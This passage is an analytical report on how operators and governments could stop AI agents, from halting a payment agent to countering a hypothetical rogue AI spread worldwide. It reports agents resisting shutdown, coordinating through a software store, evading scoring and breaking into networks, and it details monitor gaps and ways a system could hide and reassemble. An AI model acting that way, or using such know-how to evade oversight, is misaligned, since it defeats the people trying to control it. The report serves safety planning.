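The railway's remedy can also be used here. If the harness allows the payment agent only ten payments an hour, a 30-minute delay exposes the company to five bad payments at most. The limit lowers the harm the agent can do per minute, which in the worked example decided whether staff had time for isolation before the power cut. The limit also slows everyday work, so it suits payments better than answering customers' questions.

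### The seven assumptions compared

| Assumption | What it does in the older field | Does it hold for AI? | What follows for the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard does not react | Lets engineers treat failures as chance | Usually for ordinary faults; not for an agent that resists | Include a measure the agent cannot reach, and go to it early if the agent resists |
| A safe state is known | Gives the stop a clear end point | Sometimes, for an agent with a simple task | Name the state each measure leaves and the step that secures it |
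| The hazard stays in one place | Lets barriers run from small to large | Only inside a boundary that works | Put containment in place before the agent starts |
| Failure rates come from many comparable demands | Supplies the probabilities | For equipment and routine tasks; not for catastrophes | Use ranges, and prefer measures with few and checkable ways to fail |
| The last barrier rests on physics | Makes it independent of software and people | The barrier can; its trigger cannot | Count detection and decision in every measure; cap losses in advance |
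| The system does not change between tests | Keeps old tests valid | For breakers and contracts; not for models | Let positions lapse after each change |
| There is time to work down the list | Allows mild measures first | Only if the agent is slow or the early steps are automatic | Limit the agent's speed, and automate the early steps |

### Where the older logic still works

Much of the engineers' reasoning still applies when one organisation runs an agent on machines in a known building. The operator can map every cable and breaker, test them repeatedly, and say what will be off after a shutdown. If the agent also works inside a disconnected sandbox, the hazard cannot spread, and staff usually have time to try mild measures before harsh ones. Physical disconnection is then a true outer barrier, as in an industrial plant, except that a person has to order it.

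The evidence also suggests that most failures today involve ordinary mistakes rather than strategy. In the realistic benchmark that Perez cites, the 16% rate of resisting shutdown was among the lowest for any kind of misbehaviour, compared with 26% for minimising effort. More often, an agent exceeds its limits through a series of steps that each look sensible, or it obeys a stranger because nobody set up proper checks on who may command it. A badly configured agent, like steam, does not adapt to safeguards, so the older designs suit it reasonably well.

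One weakness of this reply is that strategic behaviour already occurs outside stylised experiments. The July 2026 agents set up their own message board and tried to evade the program that scored their work. Perez also cites the argument that a more capable system can predict which attempts would be caught and avoid them. If so, a fall in recorded incidents might mean that people are missing more of them. An operator can reasonably design the main list for ordinary faults, but should also keep a shorter list for an agent that appears to resist, containing only measures that the agent can't reach.

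### A system whose main goal is its own shutdown

A true relief valve for AI would open because of the danger itself. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, explores one that would respond to a system's abilities. Developers would make being shut down the system's primary goal and useful work its secondary goal, to pursue only if it could not achieve the first. A weak system would be unable to reach its off switch, so it would do the work, while a system capable enough to be dangerous would turn itself off.

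The design has two boundaries. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability is enough to get through it, and the off switch is just beyond. The outer one is as strong as developers can make it. Conitzer shows that developers would never create a dangerous system if four conditions held:

- Every dangerous ability has a weaker, harmless level that is already enough to pass the inner boundary.
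- Developers test a system at about that level before they try a dangerous one, so abilities do not jump too far at once.
- That system does shut itself down immediately.
- Developers then stop building stronger systems.

Perez objects that no engineer can guarantee the last condition, and Conitzer raises the same worry himself. Competing developers might keep strengthening the inner boundary until the system went back to work, as a careless plant manager might weld shut a relief valve that kept opening. The objection is sound, but it applies to every alarm that people can override, and Conitzer notes that other approaches based on shutting down worrying systems face it too.

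The condition that the system shuts itself down is at least as troublesome for a ranking. Conitzer acknowledges that imperfect training might produce a system that pursues the right goal only in situations its developers can evaluate. The safety valve would then fail in the cases where it mattered most. Like an instruction to stop, it depends on the model complying, so it can't replace a breaker or a revoked credential. A valve that works also has a drawback, because people might come to depend on a system that one day finds a way to switch itself off.

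Conitzer presents the idea as one possible tool to combine with others and warns against false confidence in it. An operator in 2026 can leave it off the list.

### What does transfer

The easiest thing to copy is the rule that a missing signal means danger. Railways follow it, and many process plants shut down automatically if they lose power or a control signal. A harness can do the same by asking a separate monitor for permission every minute and pausing the agent when no answer comes. The agent then gains nothing by disabling the monitor. If the monitor is unavailable 0.1% of the time, the agent will be idle for about nine hours a year. That may be acceptable for paying invoices, but a hospital that relies on a model to sort urgent messages would need nurses ready to take over.

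Regular proof tests transfer well for breakers, accounts, contracts and staff. La Porte is a reason to also test whether staff investigate a realistic alert that resembles a familiar nuisance alarm. Operators could also learn from each other's emergencies if shared reports described the model, harness and permissions well enough to show which cases were comparable. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers are studying the incident reporting systems of nuclear power and aviation as models for reporting AI accidents and near misses.

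Using different kinds of safeguards matters even more for AI than for a reactor, because an agent that has found a way around one software control may be able to use it on others. The two breakers at Salem failed together because the same part was worn in both.

Written sequences also transfer, with some additions. In the old railway rule books, staff could look up what each signal meant, who could give it and what to do if no further signal came. An instruction card for stopping the payment agent should cover the same points and add the steps that keep the agent stopped.

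The card should also require a confirmation after every command. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked, but nobody told them, and about thirteen people, including some children, climbed out onto the track. Staff who send a halt command and see no response may likewise cut power to a whole building even though the agent has already stopped.

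## Measures for a system that has spread beyond its operator

Cutting the power to a building stops an AI system only if every copy of it runs in that building. Suppose a system has copied itself to rented servers, office computers and home laptops in dozens of countries, and makes new copies faster than people can find the old ones. Its developer can stop only the copies on its own machines, and each cloud provider or government can stop only those within its reach.

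An AI system that has spread beyond any single operator's control is still hypothetical. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, but OpenAI could still shut them down. The evidence about how to stop such a system therefore consists of arguments, rough estimates and role-playing exercises.

### Three options that one government could use alone

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) examines three ways to fight such a system: an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools. Vermeer chose them because they might work worldwide and the United States might be able to carry them out alone at short notice. He left out local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, and attempts to deter or persuade the system. He also left out physical attacks on power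 and computing sites, which he thought would be hard to carry out worldwide.

The paper assumes that the system has spread around the world or soon will, and that officials have concluded it is an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and to the survival of the US government. Vermeer describes the analysis as preliminary. He lists the conditions under which each option would work but does not estimate how likely those conditions are.

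### An electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon that explodes in space produces an electromagnetic pulse that causes voltage surges in wires and circuits on the ground. The aim would be to destroy or disable the computers, communications and power equipment the AI system depends on.

Ordinary buildings weaken this effect considerably. At full strength the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, which would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna and could ruin small components. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, reducing the voltage in the same antenna to about 50. Large computing facilities may be among the better-shielded buildings, while long cables and power lines pick up the most energy. The pulse could therefore leave many of the intended targets working while blacking out the cities around them.

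Vermeer estimates that each detonation would produce a strong field, above 75% of the maximum, over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States, which is about 8 million square kilometres, would take some 80 detonations, and he gives a range of 50 to 100. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The detonations could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one, and nobody knows how long.

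For the pulse to be worth using, four conditions would have to hold:

- It damages enough of the electronics that the system needs. Nobody can find this out without setting off a pulse.
- The United States has enough suitable weapons and can deliver them to the right places.
- The pulse hurts the system more than it hurts people's ability to fight back. A system with shielded robots or stored backups might recover first.
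- Other nuclear powers do not mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate.

If each condition had a 50% chance of holding once the ones before it held, all four would hold about 6% of the time. At 80% each, all four would hold about 41% of the time. These probabilities are invented, but Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four conditions can be met when the effect has to be global.

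Knowing which data centres the system is using would not strengthen the case for an electromagnetic pulse, because officials could then cut the power there and do far less harm. Without that knowledge, they would have to cover enormous areas with pulses, which takes the most weapons and does the most damage.

### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would aim to stop the system from copying itself to new machines and coordinating its existing copies, but it would not remove those copies. The table sets out three ways to attempt a shutdown.

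| What authorities would interrupt | Main obstacle | What the AI system might still do |
|---|---|---|
| Routing, by which networks tell each other which addresses they can reach | The United States would need control of nearly all the large backbone providers at once, and many are abroad | Set up new routes through smaller networks |
| The directory that turns website names into numerical addresses | Twelve organisations run its central servers, and stored copies would keep many lookups working for about a day | Use the numerical addresses directly |
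| Physical connections at exchange points and undersea cables | There are more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned cables, besides private links and satellites | Communicate within countries and over the remaining links |

Vermeer considers the domain name directory the easiest of the three to shut down. Nine of the twelve organisations that run its root servers have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But the directory exists because people find names easier to remember than numeric addresses, and a capable AI system may not need it. Shutting it down could cut off most human users and leave the AI system online.

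He thinks it would be impossible to physically disconnect the whole network quickly enough to be useful. Authorities could disrupt most traffic by disabling a small share of the busiest connections, but the remaining traffic would continue more slowly.

Slowing the network would hinder copying much more than coordination. Suppose the system's weights take up one terabyte and it normally sends them at one gigabit per second. Sending a copy takes a little over two hours. If the shutdown removes 99% of that capacity, it takes about nine days, which gives investigators time to find the transfer. But a short instruction to an existing copy still arrives in under a second. A partial shutdown is therefore most useful while the system has few copies. It is less useful against a system small enough to run on a laptop, because there is less to send.

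Shutting down the internet would cause harm at once, because banks, emergency services, armed forces and the control systems of power and water plants all rely on it. Vermeer expects massive economic damage and significant harm to people, depending on which services fail and for how long. People would also have to organise the search for the remaining copies of the AI system without the internet.

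### AI tools that compete with the system or remove it

The third option is to release other AI programs against the system. One kind, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would spread from machine to machine and use up computing power, leaving less for the rogue system. The other kind, hunter/killer AI, would look for copies of the system and delete them.

Both would have to break into machines and stay there. He assumes this would be possible, because a rogue system that had spread worldwide would have shown that AI could do it. Digital vermin would also have to adapt faster than the rogue system could remove them. Ideally they would contain a kill switch so that people could get rid of them afterwards, but the rogue system might find the switch and use it. He treats the switch as optional, since authorities might care more about defeating the rogue system than about removing the vermin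 later, although leaving it out would create a second program that nobody could stop.

A hunter/killer AI has to be strong enough to beat the rogue system and still remain under human control. Vermeer suspects that these requirements may conflict, because the limits that keep the hunter under control could also make it lose. The hunter's advantage would be computing power, since it could have whole data centres to itself while the rogue system might have to scavenge from scattered devices.

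He considers AI tools more likely to work than the other options and less destructive to infrastructure, but calls them highly speculative. The main danger is losing control of these tools too. Digital vermin would also slow down other programs on the machines they occupied, including computers in hospitals and banks.

### The order that the paper supports

Vermeer gives an example of combining the options, in which authorities could release AI tools first, then shut down the internet to limit further spread, and keep the pulse as a last resort. He orders the options from least to most destructive but does not compare how likely each is to work, so this isn't a ranking by reliability.

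Releasing the hunting tools first has a practical advantage, because they need a working network to spread. But if they take days to work, the rogue system can use those days to make more copies, and the later shutdown will achieve less. Gruetzemacher would instead cut off the infrastructure first and use the hunting tools afterwards, because the tools cannot immediately deprive the system of what it runs on.

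His order seems better against a system that is spreading quickly, because the tool is untested and trying it first would give the system more time to spread. However, someone would then have to get the tool into disconnected networks. Authorities could install it in advance on machines they control, but they could not get it onto anyone else's until they restored some connections.

Gruetzemacher reviewed the RAND paper before publication and builds on it in his own work. The two are therefore not independent judgements, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

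### Three classes of response

Gruetzemacher sorts responses by how much they disrupt critical infrastructure. Each class has separate measures for hostile systems and accidents.

| Class | Against a hostile system | In an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no serious disruption of infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI countermeasures | Automatic stops, sandboxes, points where a person must approve |
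| 1: significant restrictions | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying the system computing power | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, national network separation |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production | Shutdowns in several countries at once, cutting links across borders |

A system that has spread beyond its operator requires at least a Class 1 measure. An internet shutdown is in Class 1, and a nuclear electromagnetic pulse could produce the conditions of Class 2. Gruetzemacher lists AI countermeasures in Class 0 but puts the RAND paper's tools in Class 1, though he acknowledges that the boundaries between classes are unclear.

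He proposes that authorities move to a class when the damage from the incident is about as large as the damage the response would do. This is a sensible starting point, but it sets the threshold too low for an unreliable measure. As with the ratio rule, the harm has to exceed the cost of the measure divided by its chance of success. Officials may also be wrong about the threat. If L is the harm the system will do unless somebody stops it, c the harm the measure does, p its chance of working and q the chance that the threat is real, the measure is worth using only if

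L > c ÷ (p × q)

If shutting down the power grid has a 10% chance of working and officials are 50% sure the threat is real, the disaster must be at least twenty times as bad as the shutdown to justify shutting it down. Almost any measure passes this test if the disaster is human extinction, so the main question is how sure officials are of the threat. Gruetzemacher asks for extremely high confidence before any Class 2 measure, but admits that officials may be unable to get it quickly.

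#### Why a last resort may not work

In the earlier worked example, with one company and one agent, all three measures failed in only one emergency in 10,000. Suppose that against a system that has spread, AI tools work 30% of the time, an internet shutdown 20% and a pulse 10%, and that their failures are unrelated. All three then fail in

0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504

or about half of all emergencies. The pulse raises the overall chance of success only from 44% to about 50%. It belongs last because it does so much harm for each chance of success, and in many cases the right decision would be to leave it out altogether.

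The true figure could be worse, because the failures probably have a common cause. A system capable enough to defeat the hunting tools is also more likely to have prepared for a loss of connections. Each attempt also uses up some of the resources people need for the next. After a pulse, they might have no power, computers or means of organising another response.

### Removing the threat before lifting the containment

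A successful shutdown may leave the system dormant or cut off but intact. Gruetzemacher warns that if authorities then restore the power or the network, the danger will be nearly as great as before. He therefore adds a second stage, threat neutralisation, between containment and recovery.

In an accident, this stage may be simple. If several systems were escalating each other's behavior, engineers can remove whatever let them coordinate, restart them in a limited safe mode and watch them before restoring full service.

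A lack of network activity is poor evidence that a hostile system is gone, because the system could have prepared for the shutdown. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that splits its weights among thousands of consumer devices and leaves a small program running to monitor the news. When the program finds reports that authorities are relaxing their measures, it reassembles the system, which now also has information about how people responded the first time. He concedes that the system might run very slowly in this form.

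The surest remedy is to leave some of the containment in place. Authorities might restore electricity but keep networks disconnected until they had replaced the computers and network equipment. Gruetzemacher thinks they would be unlikely to do this unless the incident had nearly destroyed civilisation. A cheaper approach would be to reconnect one region at a time, so that a mistake exposes only that region.

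An estimate of a measure's harm should include the time spent searching for dormant copies. If a network shutdown does 10 units of harm a day and stays in place during a 60-day search, it does 600 units of harm, even if containment took only an hour. A measure that stops the system quickly but makes the copies hard to find may do more harm overall than a slower one.

### Finding the copies and slowing their spread

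Most of these difficulties are smaller if authorities know where the copies are. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), a paper by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists four capacities that governments would want in an emergency.

The first is the ability to find which machines a rogue system is running on, for example by tracing its internet address. They consider this manageable if the system is in a few data centres, but perhaps impossible if it is on thousands of personal computers.

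The second measure is to slow the system's spread. The system has to deal with companies to rent servers or earn money, so cloud providers, financial services and freelance work websites could check that their customers are real people. Governments could also look for and fix software weaknesses beforehand, and ask the public not to help the system. These measures do little harm compared with others in this field and remain useful even if nothing else works. But identity checks don't stop the system from using machines it has broken into.

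The third capacity is last-resort shutdown. For a system that has spread widely outside data centres, Barnett and colleagues suggest research into shutting down parts of the electrical grid, electromagnetic weapons and far-reaching cyberweapons. They say it is unclear whether shutting down such a system is technically feasible. The fourth is a set of circuit breakers in stock markets, power grids and supply chains, to keep a failure in one from spreading to the others.

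Their ratings of how ready various technologies are support the same conclusion. They see no technical obstacle to tracking shipments of AI chips through manufacturers and distributors, but they rate chips that report their own location and controls on consumer computers as lacking working prototypes. Governments could therefore start now on a register of large data centres, which would help while a system was still confined to them. Governments would have far fewer usable measures once the system had moved to ordinary computers.

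### What officials chose in RAND's exercises

RAND tested how people might decide in such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and had two hours to advise the president.

In the first half, a cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems, and 26 people had died in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories.

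In the first half, the participants' choices depended mainly on whom they blamed for the attack. If China had launched it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for instance against Taiwan. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They could not do both, so if they wrongly blamed China, they could have lost the partner they most needed.

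They also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They named strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. These measures are mostly narrow, and officials can also start them before the investigation ends.

In all four runs, participants wanted to attack the AI agents once they knew about them, but were unsure how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. The table shows what they wanted to do and what they lacked.

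| What participants wanted to do | What they lacked |
|---|---|
| Shut down the machines most at risk without shutting down everything | A list of those machines, arrangements with the companies that make and run them, and switches that work after a break-in |
| Disconnect vulnerable infrastructure before the agents reached it | Knowledge of what to disconnect first, and backups to restore it |
| Weigh the harm of their own emergency measures | Estimates of the effects on society and the economy |
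| Coordinate with companies, allies and China | Communications they could trust, and an existing private channel to China |
| Tell the public what to do | Agreement on whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines or leave them alone |

Many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to agents that had spread so far. The scenario was invented, and its designers had already decided how far the agents would spread, so this judgement is not evidence of how likely such a spread is. Analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled 33 of the 50 places across the four runs, and current or former officials filled the other 17. Participants did not have to prepare, which may explain part of their uncertainty.

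The missing lists and contacts are more convincing, because officials in a real crisis would need them too. Supplying them would also be cheap compared with anything in Class 2. Smith and colleagues plan further runs that give participants some of the missing capabilities, and these should help show which ones make a difference. Vermeer, who helped write the report, similarly argues in his own paper that planning with other countries in advance would make quick local and national responses possible, so that no government would have to rely on a global measure that is unlikely to work.

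### Making a shutdown survivable

Gruetzemacher argues that governments should also prepare society to live through a shutdown. This would save lives and make leaders more willing to order a shutdown when they need to. He gives priority to food, medicines and electricity. Food may be the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, though he says no state has acted on their findings.

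Halving the harm a measure does lowers the threshold for using it as much as doubling its chance of success. Suppose a network shutdown does 1,000 units of harm and works 20% of the time. It is worth using against a threat that would do more than 5,000 units of harm. If stocks of food and medicine reduce the shutdown's harm to 500 units, that threshold falls to 2,500. To lower the threshold as far by making the shutdown more reliable, engineers would have to raise its chance of success to 40%, and they could not test whether they had managed it. Governments can test a food reserve or a hospital's backup power in an ordinary exercise, and both are also useful in floods and wars.

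The argument also applies beyond emergency planning. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy. The essay *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that defences able to stop a superintelligent system from doing harm would also protect against people who deliberately misuse one.

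Gruetzemacher also expects a deterrent effect, because an AI system that considers seizing control may be less likely to try if it knows that people can survive a shutdown and would therefore order one. Deterrence works only if the system weighs its chances and has something to lose by failing. He notes that a system that expects its developer to replace it soon might take large risks anyway. Deterrence also does not help in an accident, where no system is trying to take control.

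Some emergency preparations could also help a rogue AI system. Batteries and generators keep hospital patients alive during a power cut, but they can also keep the system running in a data centre. The backup copies of software that allow a bank to reopen may also contain the system. Planners should therefore start with things that people need and an AI system does not, such as food, clean water, medicines and manual controls. Where a building needs both backup power and computers, engineers can wire them so that staff can switch off the computers separately.

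## Deciding when to move to the next measure, and who may order it

A ranked list shows which measure to try second, but not how long staff should wait for the first to work or who may decide that it has failed. A better ranking would not have changed the decision of OpenAI's on-call staff, who investigated the alert of June 27, 2026 and let the evaluation continue.

Perez argues that stopping a system is an institutional practice as well as a technical one. People have to decide what they can interrupt, who may do so, what evidence justifies it and whose knowledge counts. An operator can write down the answers before an emergency, in a page or two for each agent.

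### What to write down for each measure

Each measure on the list needs five entries:

- a trigger that two people would read the same way, such as "a payment appears after the halt" and not "the agent seems out of control"
- a time limit, after which staff move on even if the measure might still work
- a named person who may order the measure without asking anyone, and a deputy
- a test that the measure worked, using records the agent cannot alter
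- a default, meaning what happens if nobody answers

More people should be able to order a narrow stop than to end one. Anyone may press an escalator's stop button because stopping it is usually safe, and pausing an agent that pays invoices is usually safe too. Restarting the agent after misdiagnosing the problem could do far more harm than a needless pause, so fewer people should be allowed to restart it.

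The time limit depends on what staff lose by checking an alarm before they act on it. Let q be the chance that the alarm is real, r the harm the agent does per minute if it is, and S the cost of a needless stop. Stopping at once wastes (1 − q) × S on average. Checking for T minutes first avoids that waste if the check identifies every false alarm, but it allows q × r × T of harm. Checking first is therefore cheaper only when

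T < (1 − q) × S ÷ (q × r)

Suppose one alarm in five about the payment agent is real, a real one costs £200 a minute until the agent is halted, and a needless halt costs £1,000. If a check identifies every false alarm, staff should run it before halting the agent only if it takes less than 20 minutes. If it identifies only half of them, the limit falls to 10 minutes. If the agent is running the payroll and could lose £2,000 a minute, even a perfect check has to finish within two minutes.

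Holding a single invoice costs only £20 when the alarm is false, so the formula gives 24 seconds. No clerk can check an invoice that quickly, so a program should hold it at once and let the clerk check it afterwards.

### A written example

The table gives a procedure for the payment agent. The company has shortened the lifetime of the agent's tokens to five minutes, and the defaults are carried out by a separate machine on which the agent has no account.

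| Measure | Trigger | Who may order it | Time limit | Test that it worked | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the invoice | The monitor finds an invoice unusual | The monitor | None, because it acts at once | The payment is not in the bank's queue | The invoice stays on hold |
| Halt the agent | Three held invoices in an hour | Duty engineer or any finance clerk | 10 minutes to show that the alarm is false | The network proxy logs no new requests for two minutes | The separate machine halts the agent |
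| Isolate the agent | The halt fails its test | Duty engineer or deputy | 5 minutes, the life of a token | The bank rejects a £1 payment made with the old credential | The separate machine revokes the credentials and closes the network |
| Freeze the bank account by telephone | Isolation fails its test, or a new payment appears after it | Finance director or deputy, both known to the bank | 10 minutes to reach one of them | The bank confirms the freeze and reads back the last payment | The duty engineer may order the freeze |

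Suppose the third odd invoice arrives at 10:00 and the duty engineer doesn't answer. At 10:10 the separate machine halts the agent, which takes a minute. By 10:13 the proxy's log shows that requests are still arriving, because the halt missed a helper agent. The deputy immediately orders isolation, and at 10:19 the bank rejects the test payment. The company doesn't have to freeze the account, which would also have stopped wage payments.

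If isolation had failed too, finding the finance director might have taken ten minutes and the call to the bank another ten, so the freeze would have come at 10:39. The bank in the earlier example released fraudulent payments after an hour, so this procedure leaves the monitor 21 minutes to notice the fraud. Adding up the time limits is worthwhile for any procedure, because the total can be too long even when each limit looks reasonable.

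The page also needs an instruction for skipping steps. If the agent has altered its harness or disabled the monitor, staff should isolate it and call the bank at the same time, without waiting for a halt to fail.

Outsiders have to know the procedure too. The bank must recognise the finance director's deputy, and the cloud provider must know whose order to accept at night. Two RAND papers from 2025 make a similar case at government level. As Gruetzemacher summarises them, Somani and colleagues emphasise organisational readiness and coordination among many parties, while Boudreaux and colleagues call for urgent planning and focus on the institutions a response would need.

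### People put off costly stops

Trained people may not stop even when a clear rule requires it. Airline rules require pilots to break off a landing, climb away and try again (a go-around) if the aircraft is too fast, too high or badly aligned as it nears the runway. A 2017 study by the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent aviation body, found that crews do this in only about 3% of such approaches.

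Most of the other 97% land safely, which is probably part of the reason crews continue. A go-around uses fuel and time and has its own risks, and each safe landing gives the crew more reason to think the rule is too strict. Staff who let an agent continue after an alarm will usually do so without harm too.

The figure is a reason not to assume that people will follow a written trigger, though it can't be applied directly to AI operators, because a pilot can see the runway and a duty engineer sees only logs. In the earlier invented example, staff ordered a stop in 80% of the dangerous episodes they noticed, and the company stopped its agent in 46% of all episodes. If staff were as reluctant as pilots, the company would stop the agent in fewer than 2%.

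Halting by default reduces the reluctance because nobody has to act to stop the agent. Suppose the separate machine halts the agent unless somebody clears the alarm, and staff wrongly clear 5% of real alarms. The company then stops the agent in 54% of dangerous episodes. The default also causes more needless halts, particularly at night, when nobody is awake to clear a false alarm. The company can run exercises to measure how often staff clear real alarms, and if that share rises, it should check whether its monitor gives too many false ones.

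### OpenAI's procedure and its later versions

OpenAI changed its default response to security alarms after the Hugging Face incident. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it writes and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

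The August rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. On June 27, responders had traced the alert to agents that were using a software store as a message board and a route into the network. Because the alarm was real, the rule would have required them to pause the evaluation if the alert counted as severe enough.

Under the August version, an agent could continue for an hour after OpenAI's monitoring surfaced its activity without anyone missing a target. OpenAI's target is to issue an alert within 30 minutes, and the rule's 30 minutes begin only when the page goes out. The rule also relied on somebody answering the page. In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI said it was still working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the people it paged did not respond.

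Monitoring can fail before any of these limits apply. The monitors examine a model's written reasoning, among other things, and Fortune (2026) pointed out that this reasoning does not always reflect the model's real aims. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki replied that the company designs its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in their written reasoning. Axios reports that when a similar system at Anthropic was tested on 40 simulated attacks over ten trials, it never caught 20 of them and caught only 8 every time.

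OpenAI says its goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". On September 2 it told two members of Congress that its engineers were developing automated shutdown capabilities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). Later that month, a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. That is much faster than the targets, but it is a single case, and the account comes from OpenAI itself.

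#### Control Room

On November 9, OpenAI announced a system for carrying out the stop. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Every research job gets an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with a central service, called Control Room, that the number still has permission. To stop the job, a person or a monitor withdraws the permission through Control Room. The model then stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. The delay exists because the software briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests.

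Control Room doesn't depend on the research job's own code, which changes often and differs between teams. If Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests, so an agent that disabled Control Room would cut itself off. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reported that this default already covered research on frontier models and would cover other research within days. The drawback is that one fault could halt all of the company's research.

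In this report's terms, Control Room isolates a job from its model, but CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the underlying process can continue without model output. Control Room therefore has the same limits as cutting any agent's link to its model, and staff may still have to revoke the job's credentials.

Control Room's 35-second delay matters little if a person first spends half an hour checking the alarm. At the earlier rate of one action every ten seconds, an agent takes three or four more actions during the delay and 180 during the check. The large gain comes from having the monitor trigger the stop automatically. OpenAI now does this for at least one trigger. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the company trains its models without an internet connection and stops the work automatically if monitoring detects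 that a model has reached the internet. This trigger is a good one to automate because, once no training job has a legitimate reason to be online, a person has little to interpret when a connection is detected.

CIOL found no independent test results for Control Room and no figures for how often OpenAI has used it or how many of those stops were false alarms. Without them, outsiders can't yet estimate the system's probability of failure on demand or its rate of spurious activation.

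### Quick resets and held stops

How long a stop lasts also depends on Gruetzemacher's choice between automatic circuit breakers for accidents and deliberate escalation against hostile systems. People can reset a circuit breaker once they have investigated the accident. If the breaker fails or someone tampers with it, the systems should end up disconnected.

More senior people authorise each stronger measure, and every measure stays in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. A quick reset would let a hostile system try again using what it learned from its first attempt. He also considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for the most destructive measures, because a false alarm could shut down a country's electricity. He allows an exception, with extreme thresholds, for cases where people may no longer be able to respond at all.

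Circuit breakers are also easier to introduce. Stock exchanges and power grids already have them, whereas Gruetzemacher expects escalation to need the kind of authorisation governments use for national security.

The weak point is that staff may not know which kind of incident they have. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his framework doesn't explain how to tell the kinds apart during detection. He also describes accidents in which the combined behaviour of many systems looks like a hostile plan, although none of them has one.

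OpenAI's July incident shows how hard the classification can be. The agents evaded controls and coordinated an attack, as an adversary would, but their aim was to complete an evaluation. When they brought down the software store on July 4, OpenAI treated the problem as a security fault. It rebuilt the store, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7. Agents regained internet access just after midnight UTC on July 8.

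An operator can stop a system before knowing whether the incident is an accident or resistance. The stop is automatic and fast, as it would be for an accident, but nobody restarts the system until an investigation rules out resistance. If holding the payment agent for a day costs £5,000, and restarting an agent that is resisting would cost £100,000, the hold is worthwhile whenever the chance of resistance is above 5%, assuming the investigation would discover it. A quick restart is fine for a fault that the company has seen fifty times.

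### What the law says about who may order a stop

In 2026, the power to stop an AI system lies mostly with the companies that build, run or host it. Only seven of the forty governance instruments that Perez surveyed contain binding requirements about stopping. The table shows where the best-known laws and proposals stood in late 2026.

| Law or proposal | Status | Who could order a stop | What they could stop |
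|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Adopted, but postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | People assigned to oversee the system | One high-risk system |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 | European Commission | A model's availability on the EU market |
| AI Kill Switch Act (United States) | Before a House committee in September 2026 | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered developer's model, after a serious incident |
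| California's order of September 2026 | Expert panel studying the idea | Nobody yet | Nothing yet |
| UK kill-switch amendment | Rejected by the government | Nobody | Nothing |

Article 14(4)(e) contains the EU's stop-button requirement. Perez objects that such provisions leave the safe state undefined and rarely specify who may stop the system and when, how to deal with evasion, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time. The EU has also delayed the requirement. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that duties for high-risk systems will now begin on December 2, 2027 for some and August 2, 2028 for others. An agent that only pays invoices probably falls outside the high-risk category, which covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

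The Commission can already require a company to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the EU market, according to The Next Web (2026). That could remove a dangerous product from sale, but it would not stop copies running elsewhere, and it is a slow way to deal with an agent that is doing harm now.

#### The American bills

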